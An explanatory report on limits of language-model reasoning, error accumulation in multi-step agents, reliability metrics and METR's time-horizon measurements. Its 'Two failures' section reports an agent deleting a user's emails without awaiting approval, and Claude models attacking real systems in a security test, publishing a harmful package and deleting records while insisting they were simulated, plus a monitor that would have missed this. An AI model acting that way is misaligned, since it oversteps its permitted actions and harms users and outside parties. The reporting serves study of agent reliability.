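| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts. Server errors ended four more of Sol's attempts at 255 terms.)

As Apple had observed, strong models in 2026 still couldn't reliably do a long exact calculation in text alone. When the same models could run code, they almost never failed on problems that had no textbook solution to copy. The improvement came from running the code, at least in two smaller models. When Koplow and colleagues left a successful program in the conversation but stopped those models from running it, the models got fewer than 1% of the next terms right.

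### A limit on the computation behind each token

Sikka and Sikka (2025) claim to prove a limit that better training can't remove in *Hallucination Stations*. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, wrote the paper with his son Varin. Few people noticed it until Wired wrote about it months later. Landymore then covered it for the website Futurism in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, under the line "There is no way they can be reliable."

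The argument starts from the fixed amount of arithmetic a model does for each token. If the text so far has N tokens and the model represents each one by d numbers, it performs roughly N² × d operations, whatever the task. In one test, a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or algebra.

Some tasks need more operations than that. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative means looking at about 10¹⁷ routes. According to a 1965 theorem, some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in substantially less. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model given a task that takes on the order of n³ operations or more "will unavoidably hallucinate", that an agent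 built on it will too, and that a second agent can't in general check the first one's work.

The argument holds for a single token. If a computation needs more operations than a model performs for one token, the model can't complete it within that token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives a more precise version from complexity theory, which is that a model that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is. A language model also has a fixed number of layers, so it can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

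This limit applies to each token a model writes, not to its whole answer. A model that writes T tokens does the computation T times, and each time it can read what it has already written. For example, multiplying two n × n tables takes n³ multiplications, but each of the n² entries in the result needs only n of them. A model that works out one entry at a time never has to do more than a small part of the job at once.

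Several proofs generalize this. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a model can solve a wider range of problems when it writes more steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps are enough to reproduce any logic circuit of size T. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that if the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the input length, models can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. That includes every task that takes on the order of n³ operations for an input of length n. With no limit on steps, models can compute anything a computer can.

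Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models in only one paragraph, where they write that "intuitively" they don't believe such models escape the limit. They argue that each reasoning step has the same limit. This doesn't matter if the task splits into small enough steps. They also argue that models get far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. That is a fair practical objection, but developers can change the token budget, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

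These proofs establish that a suitable model exists, but not that trained models are reliable. The 2023 paper warns that training may not produce a model that uses its written steps well, and the Hanoi and logic-formula experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

An agent can also hand the calculation to a program, which the per-token limit doesn't restrict. For 20 cities, a standard exact method takes around 400 million steps (20² × 2²⁰) instead of 10¹⁷, and a laptop can finish them in seconds. Sikka and Sikka mention combining models with other software as a way around the limits, and agree that several models together can do more than one model alone. The claim that agents can't do functional work therefore goes well beyond what Sikka and Sikka proved.

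### The proofs of 2026

Research mathematics is a difficult case for the view that models have a low general ceiling on reasoning, because a proof can be very long and one invalid step can ruin it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

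In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every deduction. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

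Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Members of the Lean community confirmed it the next day, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independently written proof checkers accepted it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), AI had by then helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September.

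These results show that language models can take part in long, exact reasoning, but they aren't evidence that Claude can write 17 million lines without a mistake. Lean rejects invalid deductions, so a model can make mistakes along the way and still end up with a correct proof, whereas the models in Apple's puzzle experiments had no checker to catch their mistakes.

People also contributed, at least to the Riemann proof. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and chose the initial approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. In his letter, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

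The models can't have memorised these proofs, but they may still rely heavily on known ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people "had toyed with" but never put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different.

The Riemann proof also counts against the claim that agents can't check each other's work, because an agent that can run Lean can check a proof it could not have found. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof, but software certified it in a day.

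### Tasks without a checker

Commentators disagree about how far this ability extends beyond mathematics. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which would include much of AI research. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond maths and coding, so a model could settle the hardest conjectures and still struggle to plan a wedding.

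There is some evidence for a gap, but it predates the Riemann proof and doesn't cover the models behind the autumn's proofs. *BrainBench* (March 2026) groups common-sense questions by the kind of mistake they are likely to cause. On questions with an unstated physical condition, like the car wash question, the models averaged 40% and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73%. On questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning came last with 47%, well behind the much weaker GPT-4o mini with 73%. The scores differ in steps of about seven points, so each is probably based on few answers.

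Even a model that reasons perfectly needs to know what would count as a correct answer. The people who verified the Riemann proof had to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis, which they could do because mathematicians had already stated the hypothesis in Lean. Someone who asks an agent to organise a wedding hasn't written down every condition that matters. A program that checked answers only against what the user typed would accept "walk" as an answer to the car wash question.

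## How errors accumulate when an agent works in many steps

An agent that repairs a program or books a trip may take hundreds of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. Real agents may do worse or better than the usual estimate of the damage, which wrongly assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes them. Seeing its own errors can make a model more error-prone, while tests and other feedback help it recover.

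### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find how long a task can be before the success rate drops to s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms, which gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 99% accuracy per step, the agent has even odds of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has even odds of finishing 693.

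| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of 1,023 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 90% |

A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, so an agent that gets one move in a hundred wrong would solve it about once in 29,000 attempts. The same calculation helps explain why success rates can collapse suddenly. A ninth disk doubles the number of moves, so DeepSeek R1's 18% success rate with 8 disks in Apple's puzzle study should fall to about 3% with 9, close to what the researchers saw.

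Both sides of the dispute can use this formula. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means writing one token at a time). In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a much more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a gain of less than one point on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Scores on short tests could therefore level off while the length of task an agent can finish keeps growing exponentially.

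### Ord's half-life model

Real work doesn't divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by measuring a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, looked at METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found that they roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. An agent then has a half-life T, like a radioactive substance, and completes a task of length t with probability

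2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The task length an agent can complete with 80% reliability is about 0.32 times its half-life (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), where the half-life is the length it can complete with 50% reliability. The 99% length is about 1/70 of the half-life, and the 99.9% length about 1/700. An agent with a half-life of ten hours could therefore do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, but only nine-minute tasks with 99% reliability. At the time, half-lives were doubling every seven months, so Ord estimated that the 99% length would reach any given value about four years, or roughly six doublings, after the half-life did. Faster progress would shorten that gap.

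The model turned out to be somewhat optimistic about short tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% lengths four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, where a constant risk predicts about three times. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's results with a curve that lets the risk change as a task goes on:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the length scale. If k is 1, the risk of failure is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the risk falls, so an agent that has survived the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped his assumption that the risk is constant.

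A falling risk of failure makes very long tasks more feasible but, for a given 50% length, makes high reliability harder to reach on short ones. With k at 0.6, the 99% length is less than a thousandth of the 50% length. METR's curve fits the data about as well and gives a 99% length about twenty times longer than Hamilton's. Ord calls these lengths "deeply uncertain". That is a serious gap in the evidence because much useful work needs 99% reliability or better.

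The risk may only appear to fall, as Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of six minutes. An agent would complete about 47% of one-hour tasks. If the risk were constant across all tasks, it would complete 22% of two-hour tasks. It would actually complete 44%, because it already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour. The overall success curve flattens even though the risk never falls within any task.

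Zhao addressed this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, an agent should be as likely to succeed in both of two runs as to succeed once on a task twice as long. If the risk falls as the agent works, two successes should be less likely than one success on the longer task. Zhao found no clear sign of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data, including o3 and GPT-5, the results suggested that the risk rises.

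This finding is fragile. In METR's newer data, it disappeared when Zhao separately analyzed tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones. It also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as a similar mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. Even if the effect is real, it could mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. To settle this, researchers need to give agents the same task at several lengths.

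### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

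The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier mistakes in the total can't explain the decline.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the history, the worse these models did. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". It probably happens because models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and another wrong sum is more probable after a page of wrong sums.

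Reasoning removed the effect, at least in the Qwen3 models the researchers tested. With thinking switched on, these models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because developers had trained them by rewarding success, or because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each turn from scratch. Deleting older turns also helped a model that didn't reason. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well, because some ran out of context window sooner and others made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

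Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six.

Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues also read published records of failed agent runs. They judged that self-conditioning might explain about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. These figures are rough, since deciding why an agent failed is subjective. They also come from older models, and the researchers say the effect is not inherent to language models.

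The million-move Hanoi experiment supports the idea that accumulated text causes many of the errors in long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues showed the model almost none of its history, and its error rate per move stayed about the same however many disks there were. Its errors still weren't fully independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter answers. Some moves were also much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong or badly formatted answers made it less likely that two votes on the same move would both be wrong.

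### How often agents recover

If an agent fixes a fraction r of its errors before they do any harm, its failure rate per step drops from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent with 99% accuracy per step that fixes half its errors has even odds of finishing 138 steps, up from 69 if it fixes none. If it fixes nine in ten, it has even odds of finishing 693, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and fixes none.

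Some agents recover from about half of their errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using desktop programs and websites. The agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725. In one case, an agent looking up a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site and continued.

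Recovery typically took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one recovery took 78. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. On web tasks, an agent running GPT-5 recovered from only 33%, but it used a different harness, so the low rate may not be due to the model. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps in customer-service and tool-use tasks.

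In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but 18% when they recovered from only some and 21% when they recovered from none. This fits the basic formula, in which a single unrepaired error ruins the task.

The agents may also have learned from their recoveries. After fixing one error, they recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 48% of later errors of a different type. This looks like the opposite of self-conditioning, but it isn't proof, because some types of error are easy to fix. An agent that makes an easy error twice will probably recover both times, even if it learned nothing from the first.

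Whether an agent recovers from an error depends heavily on what it can check. A failing software test gives it evidence that something is wrong, whereas rereading its own reasoning may not. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that models that try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. In records of failed runs, METR found that a newer model adapted to mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. But METR also found that agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback.

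Developers can also build recovery into the harness. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved copies of the agent's text and its working environment, so the agent could return to an earlier point and try again with what it had learned. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks with several models and harnesses. The method works only where the software controls the environment, so it can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent email.

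### Measuring reliability

Two agents that both score 75% on a benchmark can differ greatly in reliability. If each task is run three times, an agent that always solves the same tasks will solve 75% of the tasks in all three runs, while an agent with a 75% chance of solving each task will solve about 42% in all three. To tell such agents apart, researchers run each task k times and report "pass^k", the share of tasks that the agent solves every time.

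Real agents seem to be somewhere between these two. Zhao cites two analyses that support this. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, an agent's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In an October 2026 analysis, Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four successes out of four reduced the 50% length by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 on average. With a constant risk of failure within each task, the factor would have been four. Agents therefore repeat their successes more often than the half-life model predicts, but much less often than one might expect from a single-run score.

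The most detailed study of reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026), by a Princeton group that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. It takes four criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turns them into twelve measures.

| Criterion | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same outcome, followed similar steps and used similar amounts of time and money |
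| Robustness | Whether accuracy held up after a rewording, a tool failure or a change in data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its results |
| Safety | How often the agent broke rules, and how serious the violations were |

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which 20% to check. To help the user find the failures, the agent also needs discrimination, which means stating higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails.

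The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made tools fail 20% of the time.

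Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run, and they tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most coped well with tool failures, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newest models broke fewer rules, though charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

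It would be a mistake to conclude from this that agents in 2026 let users down as often as agents in 2024 did. The group deliberately separated reliability from accuracy. For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is now the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs scores a perfect 1, and one that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36. A new model that goes from never solving a task to usually solving it therefore becomes less "consistent", though most users would prefer it. The overall score also leaves out safety, one of the areas that improved most, because the researchers didn't want good averages to hide rare disasters.

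The study does support the narrower claim that higher accuracy doesn't automatically make an agent more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evidence is limited to two benchmarks with one harness each, and an earlier preprint contained an error in how outcome consistency was calculated, so figures quoted from it may be wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

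### Two failures that an average would hide

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, helps make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an agent that can act on its own in a user's accounts. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It had followed such instructions well for weeks on a small test inbox, but this time it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Fortune (2026) quotes her description of "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

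Yue suspected that the size of the inbox was to blame. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the inbox filled the agent's context window, so the software compressed the earlier text. Compression can drop an instruction, which would explain why the agent stopped waiting for approval. But Yue wasn't certain, because she had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" and thought she might have missed one.

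If the compression caused the deletions, weeks of success on the test inbox were almost no evidence of how the agent would handle the real one, because the small inbox may never have filled the context window. A badly labelled email and a mass deletion would also each have counted as one failure in a success rate from the test inbox.

The other case involves much more capable models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed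 it was part of the exercise and deleted some of its records.

In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in the September assessment. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding text, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Making the evidence clearer within the original run hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and a reckless willingness to continue with the task. As in the adding experiment, the model's judgment was worse when it could see its own history, but this time it was a reasoning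 model.

Chance also affected the outcome. An internal research model identified its surroundings as real and stopped its attack, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same record. Someone who had seen only the original run would have overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other incident of similar severity. Most of those records came from very different situations, though, so the models could still behave this way often in the same situation. When Anthropic recreated it in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

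Having another model check the agent's work wouldn't necessarily have helped. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents, and some would have blocked the attacks, but one that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated.

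## How the length of task an agent can finish is measured

Ord's half-life model and the analyses that followed it all use data from METR, which measures how long a task an agent can finish. METR calls this length the "time horizon", and its chart of time horizons against models' release dates is probably the most cited evidence that agents are improving quickly. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin notes that the forecasting group AI Futures Project called the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

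A two-hour horizon means that METR expects the agent to succeed on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. People often misread the number as how long the agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### METR's method

METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 of them, and a revised set in early 2026 had 228. One of the shortest is picking out the shell script from a list of four files, which takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Working out the rules for converting data files from examples, then writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool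 for testing financial trades by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. A program scores every attempt.

METR then times people, mostly contractors with about five years of relevant experience, on the same tasks. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. METR discards the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours (√(1 × 4)). Where METR has no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

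Next, METR runs the agent about six times on each task. Software and human reviewers search the records for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets a passing score without really doing the task. Each run counts as a success or a failure.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero as the logarithm of task length increases:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and METR chooses h and β so that the curve best matches the results. When t equals h, the fraction (t/h)^β is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β must be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

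The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's odds on a particular task can be higher or lower. On tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling its tasks and runs thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. It calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons, plotted against the models' release dates.

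### From one hour to 27

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
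| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are the figures METR published with its revised tasks in early 2026, before a small statistical correction that March. The last row is from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes that figure as noisy.

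On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The intervals are wide, but METR is more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. If it happened to choose easy tasks, every model's horizon would come out too long, but the growth from one model to the next would stay about the same.

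The estimated growth rate depends on the period and the tasks. In the 2025 study, horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. With the revised tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 (107 to 161) and 89 days for models since 2024. The November figure is about 110 days. Horizons are clearly doubling faster than every seven months, the rate METR first reported, but these numbers don't show that growth is still speeding up.

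Changing the tasks alone also affected the measured rate of progress. With the original set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress over the same period look about 20% faster.

A doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve. Tasks that take people longer were generally harder for models, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

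One possible reason is that, in METR's recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Those times are therefore a poor measure of how hard the work itself was.

In an essay on benchmarks in general, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that scores can rank models but don't measure how much better one is than another. METR's unit is better than most because everyone knows what an hour is. But the flat stretch shows that the problem Lewis describes remains. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and the flat stretch mainly affects models from before 2025, whose horizons were 2 to 15 minutes.

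### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also covered work that a program can't score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably came from the dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5.

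Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar," compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful. A design might meet the bar and still not be one a researcher would want to use, or the two results may cover different models.

One plausible reason for the gap is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

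The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers, and there is no equivalent for tasks that require judgment. There may not be one soon, since Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on those tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, whose group at Princeton did the reliability study, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

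### Working out a 99% horizon

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the 50% bar because few people would hire someone who fails half the time. METR replies that it also reports an 80% horizon, which grew at almost the same rate in the 2025 study, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. But it doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and a worked example shows that attempts to calculate one can be badly wrong.

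METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 on its original tasks and added the model to its page on 19 December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the time horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at an 80% success rate.

The logistic curve needs a value for β. The 50% horizon is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, so

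4^(1/β) = 10.7, which gives β = ln(4) / ln(10.7) ≈ 0.585.

For a 99% chance of success, (t/h)^β has to be 1/99. The 99% horizon is therefore

289 minutes / 99^(1/0.585) ≈ 0.11 minutes,

or about 7 seconds.

Ord's half-life model needs only the 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is

289 minutes × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 4.2 minutes.

That is nearly 40 times longer than the answer from the logistic curve, for the same model on the same day.

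The two methods even lead to different conclusions about whether agents were getting better. In August 2025, METR had put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to the METR report quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, from METR | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% horizon, from METR | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
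| 99% horizon, logistic curve | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 99% horizon, half-life model | 2 minutes | 4 minutes 11 seconds |

Between the two models, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed. That makes the logistic curve flatter, so it reaches 99% success at a shorter task length. The half-life model doesn't use the 80% horizon, so its estimate of the 99% horizon doubles too.

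Neither answer is very reliable. The half-life model would put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times the figure METR reported, so it is already wrong at 80%, well before 99%. The logistic curve assumes that success rates decline smoothly as tasks get longer, but METR found a jump between tasks of a few seconds, which are mostly multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, and tasks longer than a minute. The curve can't be accurate on both sides of that jump.

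The only way to find a 99% horizon is to measure it, which takes many tasks. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of a given length, a tester would need to see it pass about 299 independent tasks in a row. METR's whole set has 228 tasks, spread over every length from seconds to more than a day. Faults in the tasks would also matter far more. If the scoring program is broken in 2% of them, even a perfect agent will score 98%.

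A company that needs 99% reliability therefore can't tell from METR's chart whether an agent is reliable enough. It has to test the agent many times on its own tasks.

### Artificial tasks and a narrow field

Witkin and other critics also object that METR's tasks are too artificial, and METR accepts most of this criticism. The tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score, and they don't involve working with other people or agents. A single mistake seldom ruins a task, and the environment changes very little except through the agent's own actions.

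METR replies that these differences seem to affect the length of task agents can finish more than how fast that length grows. For the 2025 study, it rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the environment kept changing. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is reasonable evidence for models up to early 2025, but even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so it can't rule out slower progress on real work.

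METR also ran a small experiment on real work, giving five open issues from one of its own software projects to agents, contractors and the project's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 made about 30 attempts between them, and every attempt failed.

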